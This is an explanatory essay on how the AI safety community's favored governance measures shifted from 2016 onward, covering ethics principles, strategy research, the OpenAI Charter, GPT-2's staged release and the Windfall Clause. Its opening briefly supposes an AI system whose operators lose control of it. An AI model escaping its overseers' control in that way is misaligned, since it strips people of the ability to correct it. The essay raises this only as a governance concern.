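# How the AI safety community's preferred governance measures have changed since 2016

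## What a governance lever is and how to explain a change of lever

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions, in government and outside it, that affect how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field focuses mainly on the worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, or its operators might lose control of it. The worst cases, human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks.

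Since 2016 the AI safety community has favored a series of governance measures: ethics principles, basic research into what policy should aim at, policy on the supply of advanced chips, safety tests on AI models, US state laws, international bodies and, in 2026, proposals for slowing the pace of development. Some of these measures became law, and some lost most of their advocates. A sympathetic explanation is that people learned from what failed, and a less sympathetic one is that they chased whatever had money and attention that year. These could both be partly right. It is also possible that people abandoned little and the field simply grew.

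### What counts as a lever

A governance lever is a point at which outside action can change how companies develop AI or how people use it. The action may be a rule, a norm, a new institution or control over something that developers need. Computing power, or compute, is the standard example, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips running for months. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, calls compute a key lever because officials can measure it and because access to it decides who takes part.

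Scholars also use the word for the tool that acts at such a point. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, defines a lever as any tool or intervention that an important actor can use to affect how advanced AI turns out, the conditions that shape the problem, or the decisions of other important actors. The review sorts levers by who holds them. For example, a developer's board can have the authority to pause research, chip makers could build shutdown mechanisms into hardware, legislatures can require licenses, and campaigners can organize strikes or shareholder votes. Influence over other actors' decisions is an important part of the definition, because a campaign group can't stop a training run itself but may persuade a legislator who can.

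The number of changes of lever one counts depends on whether a lever is defined by what it acts on, such as compute, or by the tool used, such as export controls. Export controls stop buyers in certain countries from getting advanced chips. A compute threshold places legal duties on models that took more than a stated amount of computation to train. An advocate who drops export controls in favor of thresholds has changed tools but still relies on compute. An advocate who gives up on Congress and lobbies California for the same safety rules has changed little except the audience. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the most advanced AI as a field without a single center of control, where laboratories and the legislatures that fund public programs each hold a lever that others lack. In such a field, advocates who fail with one holder can turn to another, so people will move between levers even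 without changing their minds.

### Who belongs to the AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and company staff whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a broader definition of AI safety, which includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organizations talk.

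In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues call this group an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They describe four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They distinguish it from the AI ethics community, which concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause. The distinction seemed less sharp a few years earlier, when *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credited a single "AI community" with founding both the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on keeping advanced systems under human control, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI in use.

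Among research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did much of the early work until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of it, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019. The largest private funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives heavily, as did the FTX Future Fund for less than a year before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in 2022. METR (formerly ARC Evals), Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous behavior. The UK institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ safety and policy staff. The campaign groups include the Future of Life Institute, known for its open letters, and younger organizations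 such as PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode.

Not everyone at these places shares the concern. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview from early 2022, Sam Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked on AI governance because of its very long-term effects. Clarke agreed with a reader who objected that very few staff at CSET, and a minority at DeepMind and OpenAI, had that motive.

### What shows that a lever was favored

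Grants are the most concrete evidence, because money spent on one lever can't be spent on another. But they can mislead about timing. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found CSET in 2019, so the later payments don't necessarily reflect what it thought when it made them. Grants can also exaggerate a trend, since a single one, such as Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, can account for most of a year's peak. And open letters cost almost nothing, so they would barely appear in a table of grants.

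Hiring shows what an organization expects to work on for some years. But a government agency may hire because a statute requires it to, and a company's safety staff may spend their time on the next product release.

Counting papers is easy but gives an inaccurate picture of which levers this community prefers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, so much of their work is in forum posts and private memos. The Institute for Law & AI's review, which aimed to be broad, estimated that it covered 70 percent of the relevant work at best, partly because so much is never published. Papers are also more likely to cover levers that raise interesting questions than levers that mostly call for lobbying.

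Career advice and training courses from organizations such as 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact influence which levers newcomers work on. But advisers tend to recommend work where one more person adds the most. They may recommend a lever because it is short of staff and stop once it has enough, even if they value it as much as before. Courses lag behind changes in the field's views because someone has to write the readings first.

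Stated plans come closest to a direct answer, although organizations write them for donors and officials as well as for themselves. Surveys avoid some of that problem. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, meaning aims more specific than "reduce existential risk" and less specific than a single project. It measured preferences about as directly as one could hope, in the weeks before the release of ChatGPT changed the politics of the subject, but more than half of those asked did not reply. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, polled 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023 and found overwhelming support for a long list of practices,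 including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Such broad support does not show which practices the experts would give up if they had to choose.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

**Learning** means that people changed their minds about whether a lever works because of experience with it or new facts about it. In that case, the evidence comes before the change of lever, the people who change cite it, and they do not go back to the old lever even if the old conditions return. For example, an advocate who stopped trusting voluntary promises because companies broke them will not start trusting them again when friendlier executives arrive.

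**Changed circumstances** can lead people to switch levers without changing their beliefs. An election, a scandal or a new law lets them use a lever they already valued, or stops them from using their current one. If the circumstances change back, the choice of lever does too, but circumstances seldom change back completely enough to check this. One partial case is the US federal government, which became more supportive of AI safety rules in 2023 and less supportive in January 2025.

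**Fashion** means that the change of lever follows peers, money or prestige. Its signs are mostly things that are missing, such as new evidence or an assessment of the old lever. Because so much of the field's work is unpublished, it is hard to show that these don't exist, so a claim of fashion also needs positive evidence, such as a cluster of organizations that all changed levers within months of a large funder.

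**Accumulation** means that the field added levers as it grew and kept the old ones. An old lever's share of total effort falls, but the amount of effort spent on it stays level or rises. Compute governance seems to partly fit this pattern. In May 2025, well after the first wave of interest in chips, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still treated compute governance and security as the usual main levers, and listed alternatives such as steering key researchers toward safer work as neglected.

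Political scientists draw similar distinctions when they study why governments copy one another. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) distinguish learning from success or failure elsewhere, emulating what seems appropriate, and competing for resources. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) link emulation to legitimacy and the esteem of peers. Some scholars add coercion, as when international lenders promise aid in return for fiscal conservatism (*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, 2007). No donor to AI safety has that kind of power, but a small nonprofit with one large donor still has little freedom to go against that donor's preferences.

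### A campaign group goes to court

A hypothetical campaign group wants a factory to stop dumping waste into a river. For five years, its two staff run ten petitions a year. In the sixth year, the group starts filing lawsuits.

Suppose the minutes from year five record that fifty petitions led to one small change in the factory's permit, and the memo proposing lawsuits cites this result. Two years later a new council promises to take petitions seriously, but the group keeps suing. Learning would then explain the group's switch from petitions to lawsuits.

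Suppose instead that the group had always wanted to sue, but only people who owned land on the riverbank had the right to. In year six parliament extends the right to every resident, and the group sues within weeks. The group switched because its circumstances changed, not its beliefs, so it would return to petitions if a later parliament repealed the law.

In a different version, a larger group wins a famous case in year five, and a foundation opens a fund for environmental lawsuits. The smaller group has never counted what its petitions achieved. It sues while the fund lasts and stops when the foundation loses interest. This looks like fashion, although the change also reverses, as the move to court did after the repeal. Money makes fashion hard to separate from a real opening, because a group that could never afford a lawyer gets a real chance to sue when someone offers to pay for one.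 A dated document showing whether the group wanted to sue before the fund existed would settle the question.

Accumulation would look like a change of strategy to a reporter who covered only the court cases. When the group hires two lawyers in year six, its staff grows from two to four and petitions drop from all of its work to about half, but it still sends out ten petitions a year.

### Why the explanations mix

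Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found all four mechanisms they looked for: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbors, imitated larger cities and yielded to pressure from state governments. The effect of imitation wore off soonest. Statistics can separate these effects when there are hundreds of cities and 25 years of decisions. The AI safety community has changed levers perhaps a dozen times, and the groups involved overlap, so explanations have to rely on documents and dates.

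Different parts of the community also change levers for different reasons. A funder may study a lever, conclude that it does not work and stop funding it, and its grantees then switch because the money has moved. Someone who joined in 2024 and went straight into state legislation never had a view on ethics principles to change. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) presents the field's expansion into technical governance and the safety of whole systems as a response to critics who had found it too uniform and too focused on technology. That may be right, but the field also gained a great deal of money and staff in those years, and a field growing that fast would probably have broadened anyway.

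Copying can be a way to learn. *Mimicking and Modifying* (Glick and Myers 2012) points out that standard models of learning assume an observer can work out everything other actors know by watching what they do, which is often unrealistic. Still, a small organization that follows METR into testing models may reasonably suppose that METR knows more than it does. That inference holds only if one of the first organizations to adopt the measure assessed it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), citing Ahmed and colleagues, notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which risks making everyone think alike. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a far more hostile critique, adds that the community has overlapping funding networks. Such ties would spread a fashion and good evidence equally quickly, so their existence does not show which of the two is spreading.

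People who changed levers usually explain why, but what they say after the change deserves less weight than what they wrote before it. A former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher gives reasons for suspicion in *What just happened?*, an essay about how researchers who set out to make AI safe ended up speeding its progress. On this account, many of them wanted to pull a lever that felt important and favored arguments that justified pulling it. Big levers also brought money, prestige and closeness to power. Arguments for a chosen lever were easy to find, because any claim about the effect of one's work depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. The essay's main example is the "overhang" argument, that faster progress now uses up the easy gains and so slows progress later. People applied it to whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other input would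 limit progress.

The essay deals mostly with technical research and only a little with policy. It is also a reconstruction written years later by someone who regrets having gone along, so it deserves the same skepticism it recommends toward others' accounts. Its remedy is still sound. People should state in advance the beliefs a decision depends on, and admit when those beliefs turn out to be false. Where a grant write-up or a published plan did that, learning is fairly easy to recognize. Otherwise, the order of events is the best guide.

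### Levers and their peak years

Attention to each lever peaked in roughly the years below. The periods overlap heavily from 2023, as expected if levers accumulate, though gradual replacement of one lever by the next would also produce some overlap.

| Lever | Years of greatest attention | The idea in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | 2016–2019 | Researchers and companies commit to shared norms |
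| Basic strategy research | 2017–2022 | Work out what to aim for before asking governments to act |
| Compute and chip export controls | 2018–2022 | Governments limit who can buy advanced chips |
| Open letters and licensing proposals | 2022–2023 | Public warnings, and official permission for the largest models |
| Evaluations and scaling policies | 2023–2024 | Companies test for dangerous capabilities and tie further training or release to the results |
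| Compute thresholds | 2023–2026 | Legal duties start above a stated amount of training compute |
| International institutions | 2023–2026 | Governments coordinate through summits, joint testing and agreements |
| State legislation | 2024–2026 | US states pass rules that Congress has not |
| Elections and public campaigning | 2025–2026 | Voters and campaign money put pressure on lawmakers |
| Preparation for AI that speeds up AI research | 2025–2026 | Companies and governments track the automation of AI research and plan for it |
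| Pacing | 2026 | Developers slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up |

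## Ethics principles, 2016–2019

Ethics principles are short public statements of the values that people who build or use AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy or safety. Signing up to them is voluntary. From 2016, companies, governments and campaign groups published many of them.

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for developing good practice, and endorsed a common list of tenets. The following January, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers, executives and philosophers to the Asilomar conference center in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The organizers kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of attendees supported, which left five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The attendees wanted developers to cooperate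 so that nobody cut corners on safety, and they wanted strict controls on AI systems designed to improve themselves. California's legislature endorsed the 23 principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, published its Charter in April 2018. Google's AI Principles followed in June, after employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon on analyzing drone footage. Google listed seven objectives for its AI work, along with four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed four principles for "trustworthy" AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In May, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies.

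### What 84 documents agreed on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to collect and compare all such statements. They started from four websites that listed guidelines and screened up to 200 Google results for each of six phrases. They then followed the references in the documents they found and added new documents until 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD countries adopted their text. They found 84 documents, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Organizations in the United States and the United Kingdom issued 34, and none came from an individual African or South American country. They accepted texts in only five European languages, so they probably undercounted other regions.

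Two researchers then labeled passages by hand and grouped the labels under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

The writers agreed mostly on wording, and differed over what a principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. On responsibility, for example, some blamed developers when things went wrong, and others blamed institutions or the whole industry. Carrying out one principle could also conflict with another. Developers who want to remove bias from a system may need larger and more varied datasets, but protecting privacy means giving people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found no clear view on which principle should take priority in such a case.

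### How principles were supposed to change conduct

Supporters hoped that principles would create shared norms, as they do in a profession. An engineer told to do something harmful could cite the company's own principles as a reason to refuse. Publishing principles also put a company's reputation at stake, because staff, customers and journalists could hold the company to them. Legislators who did not yet understand the technology could later turn the agreed wording into law.

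Critics thought principles might discourage regulation rather than lead to it. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate. In his view, a company gives up nothing by signing and immediately improves its image, while the risk to its reputation lasts only as long as the public is paying attention. He found some hope in the protests at Google but thought it unacceptable for people's vital interests to depend on the convictions of individual employees.

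Mittelstadt's main argument compares AI with medicine, whose ethics the new principles closely resembled. He found four things in medicine that AI development lacks:

- **A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
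- **A professional history.** Medicine revised its norms after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American studies such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
- **Methods for applying principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees, and doctors can reason from earlier cases. Methods for building values into software exist, but people have used them mostly in universities.
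- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose the license to practice. The professional associations for computing can expel a member, who can then carry on working as before.

This prediction rests on an analogy, since Mittelstadt had no data on what AI companies did after publishing principles. He also granted that principles had not been a complete success in medicine. He argued that principles work when institutions support them, so he proposed building that support, including independent audits and licenses for developers of high-risk systems.

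### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) directly tested whether a code of ethics affects developers' decisions. The ACM, a large professional association for computing, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions and had just updated it for the first time since 1992. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They randomly assigned 78 participants to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

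Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios, on topics such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and taking work home against the rules. Each scenario offered two possible actions and an option to say they were unsure. Some came from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals. In a release from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Emerson Murphy-Hill still called it admirable to keep such a code up to date, but said that the profession now had to ask what else could promote ethical behavior.

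The experiment is weaker evidence against principles than its frequent use suggests. The control group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, and participants faced no penalty for ignoring the code. The samples were also too small to detect modest effects. In the scenario about a duty to report, 71 percent of professionals who saw the code chose the first action, against 59 percent of those who did not, a gap that could be due to chance. The study does show that a single reading of a code has no large effect on what developers say they would do. That fits a review of many studies, cited by Mittelstadt, which found that codes affected behavior only where organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

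A side result suggests that knowing about a scandal may influence decisions more than rules do. One scenario resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students had. The 19 may have differed from their classmates in other ways, so McNamara and colleagues offered this explanation only as a possibility.

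### The safety community's mixed view

People worried about catastrophic risk wrote some of the principles. The 84 documents include the Asilomar list, the OpenAI Charter and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and others.

In a promise unusual for the period, the Charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI worried that the last stage of its development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

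This promise was much more specific than "AI should be fair", and it addressed the incentive to race that many safety researchers feared most. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. No outsider could enforce the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI does not appear to have applied the clause to any rival.

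Others in the community thought that most of the principles concerned the wrong risks, and the documents give this view some support. Those that explained harm usually described it as discrimination, privacy violations or bodily injury, and Jobin and colleagues do not list loss of control over AI among the common concerns. Many AI ethics researchers complained instead that talk of superintelligent machines drew attention away from people AI was already hurting.

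Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led research centers at Cambridge, called this split a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that work on making today's systems reliable and understandable may also help with more powerful ones, and that the institutions governments build for current AI will influence how they handle later AI. Their argument gave the safety community a reason to care about ethics principles, even those that never mentioned extinction. Another group thought it was too early to ask for any particular policy and preferred to wait until research had clarified the strategic questions.

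### From principles to mechanisms

In February 2019, OpenAI tried out a practice, staged release, rather than issuing a statement of principles. It announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied how well people and software could recognize the model's text.

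In its Charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and it quoted that passage when it announced GPT-2. A written principle thus helped to justify at least one decision that had drawbacks for the company. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making independent research harder. In August, two Brown University graduates released a model of the same size that they had trained themselves, which showed that one developer can achieve little by withholding a model that others can reproduce. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

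In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. That reading is convenient for a company that earns money from releases. Iterative deployment is mainly an argument for releasing models, whereas the staged release of GPT-2 was a way to hold one back.

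In December 2019, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a way for governments to regulate AI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the current version. A government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find better methods of oversight. The aim is for elected governments, which lack technical skill, to make the value judgments without leaving the technical work to the regulated industry. The system's success would depend on governments checking the regulators well, since companies would otherwise prefer the most lenient one.

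The fullest statement of the change came in April 2020 with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage of OpenAI and 57 co-authors from 30 organizations. They observed that outsiders had trouble checking whether a company's systems reflected its published principles. Their answer was "verifiable claims", meaning statements that other people can test against evidence. They proposed ten mechanisms to make this possible:

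| Type | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutional | Audits by third parties; red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a system fail; payments to people who find bias or safety problems; sharing reports of incidents |
| Software | Records of how developers built and tested a system; research on interpreting what models do; machine learning that protects private data |
| Hardware | Secure chips for machine learning; precise measurement of the compute a project uses; computing power for academics, so that they can check companies' claims |

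Several of these measures, especially audits, red-teaming and measurement of compute, became central to later governance proposals. But companies still had to choose to adopt them, and a company with something to hide has little reason to make its claims easy to check.

### What survived to 2026

The OECD principles have lasted best. The member countries revised them in 2024, when the number of adherents reached 47. The European Union's AI Act, adopted the same year, uses a definition of AI close to the OECD's. This partly supports the hope that principles would become a basis for law, although countries agree on definitions much more easily than on duties. Hadfield and Clark note that efforts to set global standards still fail when nations try to go beyond very abstract principles.

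Legal scholars have also revived principles in a stricter form. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that governments begin by requiring developers of the most advanced AI to follow high-level principles, because officials do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor compliance, and the requirements would probably become more specific over time. This differs from the principles of 2016–2019 mainly in that developers would not be left to judge their own compliance, because Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest.

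Company principles fared worse. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to pursue certain applications, including weapons, less than seven years after making it. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. Employee protests had done much to produce the pledge, so its removal supports Mittelstadt's view that concern for its reputation restrains a company only while people are watching.

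OpenAI has neither withdrawn the promise in its 2018 Charter to assist a rival nor clearly kept it. Altman published five new principles in April 2026 (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) that do not include the promise. They include a looser expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under adaptability, Altman also promised to be open about when and why the principles change, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets as explicitly reserving the right to change course. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued that month names the five new principles as its guide.

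Journalists paid more attention to the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission, which Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, the change appeared in a tax filing for 2024, the year before OpenAI completed its conversion to a more traditional for-profit company. The removal matters less than journalists implied, because the mission in the 2018 Charter did not contain "safely" either. The absence of the assistance clause from the new principles is a bigger loss, because that clause committed OpenAI to do something.

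### Failure, or a lever that few had relied on

The order of events gives some support to the view that the change came from learning. Critics made their case in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 Brundage and his co-authors cited the difficulty of checking whether developers followed principles as a reason for moving to mechanisms. But nobody had yet measured whether AI principles changed what AI companies did. The clearest failures, Google's reversal and OpenAI's new list, came five or six years too late to explain the change.

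Principles had also never been the safety community's main focus. Open Philanthropy's large grants to OpenAI and CSET were mainly for other work, and most of the 84 documents came from companies, governments and groups with other concerns. The community therefore had little to abandon when interest in principles faded. The people who had worked on the Charter and GPT-2 learned that outsiders need a way to check a promise, but they did not conclude that companies should stop writing their own. In 2023 the leading developers wrote new promises that included tests.

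## Research before action, 2017–2022

The people who thought it too early to ask for any particular policy mostly worked at or near Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) made their case most fully. Flynn recruited staff for FHI and managed its AI strategy program, but he stressed that he was writing for himself. His readers were effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and many wanted to work on AI policy. He told them that most, including some extremely talented people, would find it hard to contribute directly for now.

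### Why Flynn thought policy should wait

Flynn used "AI strategy" to mean the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. He thought its questions were badly defined and tangled together. For instance, whether researchers should publish their AI work openly depends partly on whether one project or many will build the most powerful systems, and on how arms races start. Flynn called the work of sorting out such questions "disentanglement research", a term he made up for the post.

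His colleague Ben Garfinkel gave an example. AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or it might jump from roughly its present level to better than humans at nearly everything. People who had argued about this for years still struggled to explain their positions to one another, partly because terms such as "AGI" were vague. Garfinkel wanted a good classification of scenarios, which the field still lacked, so that someone could claim that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

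Flynn believed that few people had the talent for this work. He had tried it and failed, and he knew no way to predict who had the talent except by past success. His model of someone who had it was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, FHI's director.

Flynn argued against acting early because of path dependence, the way early choices limit later ones. Advocates who have just won a law will find it hard to pass the opposite law, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. Yet the field did not know whether it wanted a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should pay for every accident their systems caused, even when they had been careful. Flynn had heard thoughtful people consider whether antitrust law might be bad in this area and invasive surveillance good. He found both ideas very counterintuitive and took them as a sign that ordinary political instincts might not apply to AI.

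Much policy work was therefore "necessarily on hold". Flynn made an exception for asking governments to fund safety research, commit to the common good and avoid arms races. He tentatively added asking for research projects in neutral countries, run by several governments. Miles Brundage, who commented on the draft, pointed out that a big new project might leak information and politicize the issue. Governments could instead subsidize existing developers that accepted inspections.

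Flynn thought everyone else should build skills and seek influential jobs, especially in the US federal government. He expected that the community might have only a short time to mobilize on a large scale once the strategy became clear.

Some readers of his draft questioned whether disentanglement was so central. They disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions remained unanswered and how much the answers would help. If there were plenty of such questions, ordinary researchers could start on them at once, and the shortage of rare talent would matter much less.

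### Dafoe's agenda and the Windfall Clause

The following year, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who also worked with FHI, gave those ordinary researchers a long list of questions in *AI Governance*. He observed that government and company leaders were already asking for advice on AI policy, while scholars had barely studied the subject.

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters. Research on the technical landscape would cover what kinds of AI are possible, how quickly they may arrive and what it takes to build them. Research on AI politics would cover what companies, governments and publics want, and how they might avoid an international arms race. Research on ideal governance would cover what institutions people would create if they could choose. In a draft that Flynn quoted, Dafoe compared the field to planning a new city, which requires people who know the price and strength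 of steel, people who understand what the residents and businesses want, and people who can propose a master plan.

The draft agenda had a fourth cluster, policy, for the measures that would put governance plans into practice. The published agenda lists only three clusters, although policy reappears in Dafoe's slides, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019). In the abstract for a Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe wrote that solutions were needed by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". He was more encouraging to newcomers than Flynn. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he advised them to start from their own background and interests instead of looking for the most important neglected problem.

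One of the best-known proposals from this circle is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe published in 2020 with Flynn, Dafoe, Garfinkel and two others. Under the clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any profits above an extremely high level. It was meant for a case in which one company builds very advanced AI before its rivals and earns more than any company ever has. That prospect might tempt developers to skip safety work to come first, and it might leave most of the world with little share in the gains.

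The clause bases what a company owes on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rate rises in steps, as with income tax, and each rate applies only to the profits within its step. Suppose a simple version charges nothing on profits up to 1 percent of gross world product and 20 percent on anything beyond that. If the world produces $100 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $1 trillion of profit, which is more than any company has ever made in a year. A company that earns $3 trillion owes 20 percent of the remaining $2 trillion, or $400 billion.

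Promising to share a future windfall from AI costs a company almost nothing now, because it will probably never owe anything. A company that already expected the windfall would be much less willing to sign, which is a reason to ask early. Shareholders might object to giving the money away, but "The Windfall Clause" (2020) argued that American courts leave directors wide freedom over corporate donations, since goodwill can benefit the company.

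The Windfall Clause suited people who were unsure about strategy, because it does no harm if the windfall never comes and does not depend on whether advanced AI arrives in ten years or fifty. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Sam Clarke classed it as tactics research, which looks for plans to achieve a goal, while strategy research looks for the right goals. He thought tactics research could be worth doing before anyone had settled the goal, because researchers learn from it and it helps build an academic field.

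The clause looks like a weak way to discourage racing. In the example above, the winner keeps four-fifths of the excess, and a developer that wants power or prestige more than money has the same reasons to hurry as before. The promise would also be hard to enforce against a company worth trillions. No leading developer is known to have adopted it. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in 2019, capping its investors' returns and assigning anything above the cap to its nonprofit, but it gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. It had agreed to the limit when enormous profits were a remote possibility and dropped it once they looked more likely, as a critic of the Windfall Clause would have predicted.

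### What Flynn's readers objected to

In the comments on Flynn's post, a reader with experience of medicine doubted that clever outsiders could work out a strategy by thinking. The reader argued that someone who had worked in the medical establishment for years could refute ten smart effective altruists' hypotheses about it in minutes. The reader saw the governments and companies that AI strategy depends on as just as complicated, and thought people should learn about them by working in or with them. Flynn also wanted people to take government jobs, but mainly so that they could carry out a strategy once others had found it.

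The field moved toward the commenter's view. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021) recommended that most people who wanted to do strategy research first gain experience in an important government or a top AI company, ideally both. He led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, which had by then set up a fellowship for people new to US technology policy. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* makes the related point that advocacy can change researchers' view of which policies are worth developing.

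Other readers worried that waiting would take too long. One put the window for effective action in some areas at one to five years. Another, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, argued that delay would let less careful people write the policies and earn the reputations that bring later influence. China had just published a national AI plan, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. This reader also used path dependence to argue against Flynn, reasoning that if early choices are hard to reverse, leaving them to others can do more damage than making a few mistakes. The reader hoped that early advocates could introduce officials to AI as a safety problem before they came to see it as a matter of military advantage.

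Later events support part of this. Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and its final report in 2021 presented AI largely as a contest with China. But Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, sat on that commission, so early involvement evidently did not guarantee the framing the commenter wanted. The timing was also off. Some policies moved quickly, and several effective altruist groups sent comments on the EU's AI Act instead of waiting, but the largest opening for AI policy came after the release of ChatGPT, five years after Flynn's post.

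The objection that has held up best came from a commenter who asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear. The commenter suggested that foreseeing every pitfall of a policy might be hopeless, and that it might be better to start with something, watch the results and adjust.

### The missing consensus in 2021

After hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe, and whether anyone could make a superhuman system built with familiar methods reliably share human values. He suspected that they agreed less than they had a few years earlier. That may only be because the field had more veterans by then, and therefore more opinions.

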